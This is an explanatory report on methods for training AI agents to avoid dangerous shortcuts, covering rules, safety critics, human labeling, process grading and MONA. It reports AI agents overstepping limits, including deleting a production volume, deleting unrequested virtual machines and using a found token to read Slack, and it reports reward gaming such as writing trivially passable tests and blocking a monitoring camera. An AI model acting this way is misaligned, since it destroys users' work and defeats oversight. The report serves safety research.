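A rule catches every instance of the shortcut it describes, including those that end well, but the agent receives no penalty for a shortcut that no rule describes. Li and Shi identified their penalties by hand, from knowledge of each domain, and say that finding them automatically is an open problem.

The PocketOS incident shows that a rule can miss a step very similar to the ones it covers. A training penalty worded like the git rule that the agent quoted would not have applied to deleting a volume at Railway. Adding volumes to the list is easy after April 24, but someone would have had to think of it before then.

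More general rules can help. In one experiment, Li and Shi replaced all their handwritten rules for the file-handling tasks with three general ones. These used only error codes and a label for each tool as observing, changing or verifying something, or ending the task. The agent learned almost as efficiently as before. A general rule against changing something before inspecting it might have caught the PocketOS deletion if someone had labeled Railway's delete request as a change. But the airline experiment shows that general rules can also fit a task so badly that they stop the agent from working.

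Rules also share the weaknesses of counting skipped checks. They don't account for the stakes unless someone writes in exceptions, and an agent can comply in form only. A model could judge compliance instead, but when Li and Shi used the agent's own model as the judge, its judgments failed as a training reward.

Rules have the advantage of requiring no labels for individual runs, and checking them is usually quick. But a slow check can hold up training. Li and Shi found that their theorem-proving hardware often sat idle while ordinary processors checked each proof step.

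### How OpenAI trained its coding agents not to destroy users' work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model, describes a related method at a much larger scale. The company had noticed that its Codex coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. Requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that erase those edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning, which made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them.

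This makes the harm possible inside a sandbox, because the simulated user's work gives the agent something to destroy, and the training program can detect whether the agent reverted it. But the reward, as OpenAI describes it, depends on whether the edits survived. An agent that ran a sweeping reset without looking, and happened to miss the user's files, would still earn the reward. A rule like Li and Shi's would penalize the reset itself.

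To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoidance score | What OpenAI says it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Trained with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Trained with a simulated user |
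| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Same training, plus prompts to settle conflicting edits with the user |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Trained to undo only its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Trained to avoid overwrites without extra cautious prompts |

The figures don't isolate the effect of training. The score rose by 0.05 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it had already risen by 0.04 before that model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) shows almost no further gain from the same training. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes both the simulated user and new prompts in the Codex program, so the prompts may account for much of that jump.

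OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 for avoidance, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on this kind of task, scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work and 0.52 for undoing its own changes perfectly.

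An agent that never touches a file would avoid every overwrite, so OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 added a score that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, scored 0.44, the same as GPT-5.5. On avoidance alone, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 in GPT-5.5's own card. If both of Sol's scores come from the same attempts, it protected the data but failed the task in 39 percent of them. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these failures don't necessarily reflect excessive caution.

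Other kinds of deletion continued. During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them under those names in one part of the system, it substituted three others without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI also investigated a handful of customer reports of unexpected deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most common case, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. The users had typically given it full access without a sandbox.

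The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes broader training that penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions across tasks. The training also teaches the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated office work without that policy in the prompt, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, the rate was 0.0 percent for both models.

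Yet when OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though Astra had fewer serious flags overall. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

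## Learning to predict failure before it happens

Writing a rule requires someone to know in advance which step is dangerous. Recognizing a failure is often easier. A program can detect that a robot has fallen over, even if nobody can list every movement that leads to a fall. A safety critic learns which situations and actions tend to lead to failure, using labeled failures and records of many runs. Developers can then penalize an action that makes failure likely, even in runs where no failure followed.

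Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, give a standard version of the calculation. The failure label F(s) is 1 if the situation s is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and a run ends when it fails. The risk of taking action a in situation s is

risk(s, a) = F(s) + (1 − F(s)) × γ × the average of risk(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and the average covers everything that could happen next. If the run has already failed, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk one step later, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the result is simply the probability that the run ever fails.

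The equation defines the risk in each situation using the risk in the next, so training can work backward from failures. The critic, usually a neural network, begins with arbitrary estimates. For each recorded step, the training program computes the equation's right-hand side using the critic's current estimate for the next situation, then moves the estimate for the present situation closer to that value. Situations just before a failure get high estimates first, followed by the situations that lead to them.

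The discount γ reduces the risk assigned to steps long before a failure. If γ is 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen ten steps ahead counts as a risk of 0.35, and one fifty steps ahead as 0.005. Some discounting helps because, without it, every step in a long run that will probably fail eventually would look about equally dangerous. But a discount suited to a robot that falls within a few steps would hide most of the risk of leaking a password, which may cause harm much later.

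### A leaked password in three stages

Suppose a coding agent writes a password into a project file. There is a one in ten chance that an automatic backup copies the file to the company's shared code store. If it does, there is a one in ten chance that a colleague publishes the store, and if that happens, a one in ten chance that a thief finds the password and does 200 units of damage. If the next event doesn't happen at any step, someone notices the password and replaces it, which ends the danger.

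With γ set to 1, the risk at the last stage before the theft is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One stage earlier it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and at the first stage it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

| Where the password is | Runs that get this far, out of 1,000 | Risk of theft | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: project file | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Stage two: shared store | 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Stage three: public site | 10 | 0.1 | 20 |
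| Stolen | 1 | 1 | 200 |

If the file reaches the shared store but a colleague replaces the password the next day, training on results doesn't penalize the agent. Training with a critic penalizes it 0.2 for writing the password, because that was the expected damage when it acted. If the agent had also uploaded the file itself, raising the expected damage from 0.2 to 2, training could penalize it another 1.8. Neither penalty depends on whether the colleague later replaces the password.

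If training subtracted every fall in risk from the agent's penalty, the total would again be zero once the colleague stepped in. Training should therefore subtract only the risk that the agent's own actions remove. If training instead penalized the agent for the full expected damage again at every stage, the average penalty would be 0.2 + (0.1 × 2) + (0.01 × 20) = 0.6, three times the true expected damage.

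Splitting a rare failure into common transitions can also make it much easier to learn. Estimating a theft risk of 0.001 by counting thefts takes about 4,000 runs to bring the typical error down to half the risk. Estimating three transition probabilities of 0.1 and multiplying them gives the same accuracy with about 120 observations of each, or 360 in all.

The saving depends on having observations of the later stages from other sources. If all the data come from 1,000 runs that began with the agent writing the password, multiplying 100/1,000 by 10/100 by 1/10 gives 1/1,000, the same estimate as counting the single theft. The extra observations can come from other tasks and other people's mistakes that also put passwords in shared stores and on public sites, or from simulated runs that a developer restarts from the later stages. A critic can pool all these cases, provided that the risk of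 a published password doesn't depend on how it got there.

### Charging for risk and blocking actions

Lipton and colleagues, whose agents kept returning to the cliff edge, penalized danger with a method called *intrinsic fear*. It trains a simple critic network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. The training program multiplies that prediction by a weight and subtracts the result from the future reward the agent learns to expect.

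The researchers tested intrinsic fear on Cart-Pole, a simulated game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A standard agent typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while some agents with intrinsic fear survived millions of steps with only a few hundred. Other agents did badly with a short fear radius because their danger estimates rose only in the last five steps, too late to keep the pole up. A radius of 20 steps worked better. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game for the Atari, agents with intrinsic fear scored more points but died about as often as standard agents. The penalty discourages danger without ruling it out, so an agent may still accept danger where the rewards are high.

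A critic can also block actions. In SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent first practices where failures do little harm. It then learns a harder task while the critic rules out any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. SQRL also penalizes the policy for proposing such actions, with a weight that training adjusts automatically (a Lagrange multiplier). A simulated four-legged robot that had practiced at 0.3 meters per second learned to move at 0.4 and fell about 5 percent of the time while learning. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a game with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 but walked around when it was 0.05. On a harder task, turning a cube in a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method but performed worse than an agent with no safety limits.

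Srinivasan and colleagues also had to decide whose future behavior the critic should assume. In data from a clumsy early policy, careless actions follow careful ones, so the careful ones look dangerous too. So they trained the critic on recent runs in which it had already been blocking actions. The same issue arises with the leaked password. Writing it to a file is less risky for an agent that always removes it at the end of a task, and a critic trained on runs from an agent that doesn't would overestimate the risk of that step.

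Blocking an action doesn't necessarily teach the agent to stop proposing it. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used one policy to do the task and another to steer back to safety whenever the critic's estimate of risk was too high. If the task policy learned from the recovery policy's actions, it would never connect its own dangerous proposals with any result. They therefore recorded each result as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this change, the agent rarely completed a task.

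Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. But its task policy learns only with the recovery policy ready to take over, so the agent could be dangerous if a developer later removed the critic that triggers the takeover. A penalty for risk, by contrast, is meant to change the agent's own behavior.

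### Learning about failures without causing them

The main objection to safety critics, which Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) state in *MESA*, is that a critic needs many examples of unsafe behavior, but the more of them an agent produces, the less the critic has protected anyone. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) accept in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent learning only from its own experience and a failure label must fail a few times.

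The objection is especially serious for shortcuts that did not fail. If no run in the data ends with a theft, the critic's estimates for a published password and for the earlier stages stay at zero, however many narrow escapes the data include. Once the data include some thefts, the narrow escapes become useful because they show how often each stage leads to the next.

An agent can learn to predict failure from failures that have already happened or that someone causes on purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected theirs by steering the agent toward the nearest obstacle, or by making a robot arm's movements unsteady when it was close to a stack of blocks. For one task with blocks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000. The method did much worse without first training on these recordings.

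Luo and colleagues went further by using accident data from other environments. They trained a critic on several simulated robots with different physics, then adapted it to a new robot using a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller. This cut violations by up to half. However, the robots differed only in how they moved, and the definition of failure was the same for all of them. A software company could similarly use incident logs from other systems to learn new ways a database can get deleted, but not to discover a kind of harm that no log contains.

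The critic can also learn from simulated failures, as in SQRL's practice environment. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a sandbox with a fake production database. However, developers can only simulate dangers they already know about, and the critic's predictions may be wrong where the simulation differs from the real system.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead trained their critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in its training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favors and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. Actions that the policy favors but hasn't tried are therefore rated as dangerous until there is evidence about them. At each step the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes one that the critic rates as safe enough, or the least risky if none passes. In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures by up to 50 percent compared with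 earlier methods, and the agents did their tasks about as well. Failures still occurred early in training, even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, because the critic was still inaccurate.

Overestimating risk seems better suited to blocking actions during training than to setting a penalty, where it would discourage risks worth taking. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses the opposite bias, penalizing high estimates while training the critic. It then uses the critic to scale down the reward as a run's total expected violations approach a limit. In the paper's example, the limit is 25, and an agent with 20 expected violations keeps 99.6 percent of its reward. This may keep an agent within the limit, but it would do little to discourage a single shortcut.

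### Asking people to label imagined runs

Imagined runs that a person recognizes as dangerous can replace some of the missing examples of failure. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST, which learns a simulator from recorded behavior and uses it to generate hypothetical trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels.

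Random trajectories would waste the person's time, so ReQueST generates four kinds that are likely to be informative:

- Trajectories on which several versions of the reward model disagree.
- Trajectories with a high predicted reward, which may reveal bad behavior that the model rates as good.
- Trajectories with a low predicted reward, which supply more examples of danger.
- Trajectories unlike any that the person has already labeled.

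In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The people in this experiment were simulated and always gave the right label.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with real people at DeepMind. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, and another 10 watching imagined video clips and drawing a curve of how much reward each moment deserved. They were told to draw negative rewards near the edge, so a clip in which the agent went close without falling would still lose reward.

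A standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the process, the resulting agent was about as safe. This is the best evidence that a system can learn to avoid a failure that its data don't contain. However, the ReQueST agent performed worse at its task, eating two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

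The method works only if people can recognize danger, preferably before it causes harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a small slip would break the cup. Danger is harder to see in software, because a request to delete a storage volume doesn't show which systems use the volume. PocketOS's staff didn't know what their token could do, so they might well have labeled a hypothetical version of the April 24 request as harmless.

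### When the estimates are wrong

A critic can rank situations correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Blocking may still work if the developer adjusts the threshold, but a penalty needs to be roughly the right size. In the earlier example of a shortcut worth 0.9, an estimate less than half the true probability makes the shortcut score higher than the alternative.

A danger network's risk estimates can easily be wrong. For intrinsic fear, Lipton and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, a common technique when one kind is rare. If only 1 percent of states are really dangerous, a network trained well this way will give a score of 0.5 to a state whose true risk is 1 percent. A developer who knows the true proportion can correct for this. Checking the result is harder, because distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 by counting failures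 takes about 16,000 runs, as many as it took to rank the two routes without a critic.

Unfamiliar situations cause larger errors, because a neural network produces an estimate for any input, even one unlike its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for SQRL, but it assumes that practice covered every situation and action the agent meets later. They leave unfamiliar inputs to future work.

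The critic's errors matter more when an agent trains on its estimates. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 shortcuts, each with a true value of 0.9, or a safe route worth 1.0. The critic is right about 99 of the shortcuts but underestimates the risk of the last by a factor of four. It scores that shortcut at 1.05, so an agent that explores enough will learn to take it every time. Checking shortcuts at random would show the critic to be 99 percent accurate, even though it is wrong about the only one the agent uses.

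Updating the critic as the agent learns helps only if the new data reveal the critic's mistake. If a behavior causes failure once in 1,000 runs, the agent may have made it a habit before a failure appears in the data. ReQueST addresses this more directly by searching for trajectories with a high predicted reward, to find such errors before the agent can exploit them. It still relies on a person to notice that the highly rated behavior is dangerous.

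### Critics for language-model agents

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a staged model of a language-model agent, much like the one in the password example. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and assigned every step to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The levels depend on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. They used the moves between levels to calculate the probability of a violation within five steps. They needed a time limit because every run in their model ends in a violation if it continues long enough.

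On 72 test runs, the resulting monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and gave false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent of violations and gave false alarms on 38.2 percent of safe runs.

The type of task could account for the monitor's whole score. Every communication task and 80 percent of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4 percent of programming and system-administration tasks. The test set had the same proportions. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it began would have caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 percent) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 percent). A penalty based on such estimates could be about the same for every attempt at a task, and the agent would then learn little from it in group-relative training.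 The step labels also don't reflect the content of actions, so an agent that removed customers' details from an email could be penalized as much as one that left them in.

Other researchers have worked on assigning blame more precisely. If a run fails after 40 steps, labeling all 40 as steps toward failure blames many that were fine. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes labels based on the first critical error that the agent did not correct. These labels separate the sound early steps from those already heading for failure, so they limit blame more selectively than a fixed discount does.

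*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) trained a critic with only 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The critic distinguished failures from successes well across several agents. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system either warned the agent or undid its last action and let it retry. Good predictions did not guarantee fewer failures, since an interruption can also derail a run that was going to succeed.

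*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) presents a guardrail that is a modern counterpart of Recovery RL. It is trained by reinforcement learning to detect when a violation is becoming unavoidable and to steer the agent back. The same guardrail can work with different agents.

The most thorough test, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used language models to predict the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, the system checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. The table shows how these compulsory checks affected scores, out of 100, on office-style computer tasks.

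| Agent's model | Safety score, without and with checks | Task completion, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but the checks used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, they used three times as many, and only Gemini completed more tasks safely. Optional advice was less reliable and lowered two models' safety scores on the office tasks.

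Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions given to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions instead, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. At least some of the apparent benefit therefore comes from obstructing the agent, since it breaks fewer rules when it gets less done. Anyone who trains an agent on predicted risk should run the same test, because a penalty that works equally well with scrambled predictions is probably training the agent not to act.

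The models often failed to predict the dangerous steps. Because most steps are safe, a model can miss many of the dangerous ones and still be accurate overall. Several models were much worse at finding risks more than one step ahead. If a training penalty relied on these predictions, the agent would not be penalized for the shortcuts the models missed.

These projects use predictions to monitor, warn or block a running agent, and they provide little evidence about what happens when an agent trains against those predictions. One advantage over the robot critics is that a language model was trained on descriptions of many failures that never occurred in the developer's own data. However, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents often know about a risk in general but fail to spot it in their own work, or go ahead anyway. A separate verifier that judged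 proposed actions from a more abstract description of the situation made the agents significantly safer.

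## Having people or models grade how the work was done

In process-based grading, a person or a language model reads a trajectory, the record of an agent's run, and scores how the agent did the work, and training uses the scores. A person can often judge a run without the many examples of failure that a safety critic needs, and without anyone having foreseen the exact step, as a rule requires. For example, anyone who knows how companies store data can see that an agent deleted a volume without finding out what used it, even if they have never seen that request before.

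The method comes from mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared rewarding language models for correct final answers with rewarding them for correct steps. The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers. Feedback on steps mattered for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the mathematical version of a risky shortcut that happened to cause no harm. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing reasoning errors was 14.0 percent for the best earlier system and 3.4 percent for the paper's system.

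Grading a skipped safety check is harder than grading a wrong deduction. If a student divides by zero in a proof, the grader can see the mistake on the page, and it is a mistake however the proof continues. With a skipped check, the grader has to notice that something is missing, work out whether the agent could have checked, and decide whether the stakes justified the effort. The grader also has to decide how large the penalty for the risk should be, whereas a deduction is simply right or wrong.

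### What the grader sees

To judge a step, the grader needs the user's request, the operating rules, and everything the agent had seen and done up to that point. It is less clear whether the grader should also see the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can show that the agent noticed a danger and went ahead, but it can also mislead, as when a monitor concluded from Claude's reasoning that a real system was a simulation. A developer can have the grader judge the actions first and read the reasoning afterward.

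For the deletion of customers_old, a useful rubric would have the grader judge what the action could have damaged, how likely that was given what the agent had seen, how bad it would have been, and whether the agent could have checked first. With the earlier numbers, a well-informed grader would give the guesser a penalty of 50 and note that one search would have removed most of it. If the grader can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe", the developer can't tell a penalty of 50 from one of 0.05.

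Graders can score the whole run or single steps. Like Li and Shi's penalties, a score for one step can be used alongside the outcome reward without penalizing the rest of the run, provided the grader picks the right step.

### Hiding the result

Graders should usually not see how the run ended. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Some students read that the patient survived and others that he died. The physician knew the same things in both versions, but students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived. Across the experiments, good results also made the decision makers seem more competent. Participants who were asked said that results shouldn't affect these ratings,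 so telling graders to ignore the result is probably not enough.

At a death rate of 8 percent, 92 of every 100 identical decisions would get the more generous rating. Careless agents benefit in the same way, because most careless runs end well. Suppose a grader halves the penalty of 50 when the guess about customers_old is right and doubles it when the guess is wrong. Since 95 percent of guesses are right, the average penalty is (0.95 × 25) + (0.05 × 100) = 28.75, when it should be 50.

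Baron and Hershey tested people, and a language model may be more or less biased by outcomes than those people were. A developer can find out by having the model grade the same run with two different endings and comparing the grades.

The agent's later steps often reveal the result, for example through an apology or a hurried attempt to restore a backup, so removing only the last message may not hide it. The safest method is to end the record right after the action, before the system's reply. But grading every step of a 24-step run this way means reading 24 partial records, which contain 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 steps in total. Unlike a person, a language model can reuse much of its computation from one partial record to the next.

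Grading only how the work was done also loses information. At PocketOS, only the deletion revealed what the token could do. Developers can still learn from bad results by using them to correct the rubric for later runs, without changing the grades of individual runs.

### Criteria fixed before the run

A developer can also keep the result from affecting the grade by setting the criteria before the agent starts. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.1 write a separate rubric for each training task. A rubric covers up to four areas: which tools the agent uses, what information it passes to them, what it tells the user, and whether it helps. Ordinary programs then check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges. This partly addresses the problem Li and Shi left open, which is how to find penalties without writing them by hand. The method still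 shares one limitation with rules, because a rubric leaves out any danger that GPT-5.1 fails to predict.

If p is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets in one area, its score there is 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. The run's score is the weighted average of its area scores. Suppose tool use has four equal criteria, and the agent breaks one of them by deleting a file before searching for programs that use it. It scores (2 × 0.75) − 1 = 0.5 for tool use. With full marks in the other three areas and equal weights, the run scores 0.875 instead of 1, whether or not anybody needed the file. In group-relative training, that puts it below the runs that searched.

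The loss would also be 0.125 for a scratch file, so the rubric has to account for the stakes separately. Loye and colleagues do this by giving important criteria more weight and treating some as non-negotiable, so that breaking one brings a penalty for the whole area.

They trained three models on 2,353 simulated tasks, with eight attempts at each task per round and at most four turns per conversation. The risk score below is an average over four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The tool-use score measures how accurately the model calls tools on ordinary tasks.

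| Model | Risk score, before and after | Tool-use score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7, 15.9 | 83.7, 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8, 24.8 | 85.3, 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1, 28.2 | 68.4, 71.0 |

It is less clear how much of this comes from the detailed rubric. A much cruder reward, based mainly on whether the agent refused or used only safe tools, lowered Qwen3-14B's risk score to 26.4, almost as low as the rubric did. The rubric was clearly better on Qwen3-8B, where the crude reward lowered the score only to 24.2. GLM-4.7-Flash stopped producing usable tool calls when trained with the crude reward.

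The tasks also differ from the PocketOS case. Loye and colleagues classed 2,000 of them as harmful and only 118 as benign, so the training was mostly about recognizing harmful tasks rather than being careful with innocent ones. Removing the criteria for the agent's final reply lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, compared with 5.7 for removing the criteria for its tools. One example, closer to customers_old, was a vague request to clear unnecessary files. The agent trained with rubrics asked for confirmation, while most of the comparison agents started deleting.

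### Grading single steps

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, used a language model to score each search an agent made as well as its final answer. Their agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. If someone asks how to do something dangerous, the agent may search for the details and repeat them, even where the same model without search would have refused. Zhan and colleagues scored the searches because they found that harmful answers were more common after unsafe ones.

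A safe query earns 1 and an unsafe one loses 3.5, but these scores are multiplied by 0.01, and later queries count slightly less. The final answer earns between 1 and 4 for helpfulness if it is safe and loses 1.5 if it isn't. An unsafe query therefore lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.035, and it does so even when the final answer is harmless. Training mixed 12,204 adversarial prompts with about 79,000 ordinary questions. On the ordinary questions, the agent earned a reward only if its answer was correct.

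The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| SafeSearch without query scores | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Full SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

A very small step score made a visible difference, at least for this model, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49 percent of the WildTeaming requests.

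The agent achieved some of this by searching less. It searched on 5 to 22 percent of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 73 percent after training on correct answers alone. That seems reasonable for requests it should mostly decline. But rewarding safe queries also encourages an agent to make more of them. In a version of the training with no reward for helpfulness, adding the query scores increased searching on StrongREJECT from 1.4 to 19.9 percent, and harmful answers rose from 0.2 to 1.6 percent.

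Grading can also happen before the agent acts, when there is no result to hide from the grader. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model lists three to five safety constraints for its task and proposes several actions. It then combines the better proposals and revises the worse ones, and GPT-4o ranks them on safety and effectiveness. If every proposal breaks a constraint, the agent stops. On simulated tool-use tasks, the method reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 22 to 7 percent for GPT-4 and from 22 to 4 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, with little change in helpfulness.

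LCO involves no training, so the agent is no safer once a developer removes the ranking step. A developer could train an agent to prefer the top-ranked proposals, but Wan and colleagues did not test this. They also report inconsistent unsafe rates for GPT-3.5, 7.0 percent in the main results and 2.1 percent in a later comparison. Instructing GPT-3.5 to put safety before the task also gave a rate of 7.0 percent, but this worked less well than LCO on the other three models.

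None of these projects reports how often its agents still took dangerous steps in runs that ended well. SafeSearch comes closest, because it penalizes unsafe queries that lead to harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues also sorted earlier agents' runs by whether the queries and the answer were safe. But for the finished agent, their main results give only the rates of harmful answers and of searching.

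### Rewarding the forecast instead of the result

A penalty on a step can fail to deter a shortcut that works, as with Li and Shi's rules, because ordinary training also credits the step with the rewards that follow. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest total

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

where γ is the discount.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later terms. Their agents learn to choose the action with the highest

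reward now + approval now

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer rated each step as a good idea. If a developer had trained the PocketOS agent this way, a lucky result would have added nothing to the score for the deletion.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the idea on three small problems. In one, a language model earned one reward for writing valid tests for a programming task and then another for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model earned less during training but wrote better programs. In another, an agent on a grid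 had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box so that it could earn rewards for both boxes, and MONA did not.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the run, the agent learned to influence the copy. Baron and Hershey's students gave credit for luck, which is one reason to hide results from overseers. Another, in MONA, is that an agent can arrange the results the overseer will see. Liang and colleagues (2025) instead recommend showing overseers a simulated outcome, so that an agent can't win approval with an answer that merely sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't solve that problem, but they expect hindsight to encourage more elaborate deception in very capable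 systems.

MONA reduces an agent's performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent a single bad action that the overseer approves. The PocketOS deletion took one request, so preventing it under MONA would have depended on whether the overseer saw the danger in that request.

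### How well language models spot dangerous steps

People can't read every run in a large training program, so language models would do most of the grading. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models find dangerous mistakes in agents' work when nobody is attacking the agent or asking for harm. It has 596 trajectories, with an average of 24 steps. Most of the unsafe ones began as safe runs, into which a model inserted one to three mistakes, such as submitting a bank transfer without confirming the recipient. Three people checked each candidate, and the benchmark includes only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases on which people disagree.

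| Grader | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Risky steps located |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 11% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 32% | 51% |

Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the models were instructed to lean toward "unsafe" when in doubt. In the last column, an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the mistake. Even by this generous standard, the models did much worse at finding the risky step than at noticing that something in the run was wrong. A training program must identify that step to penalize the right action.

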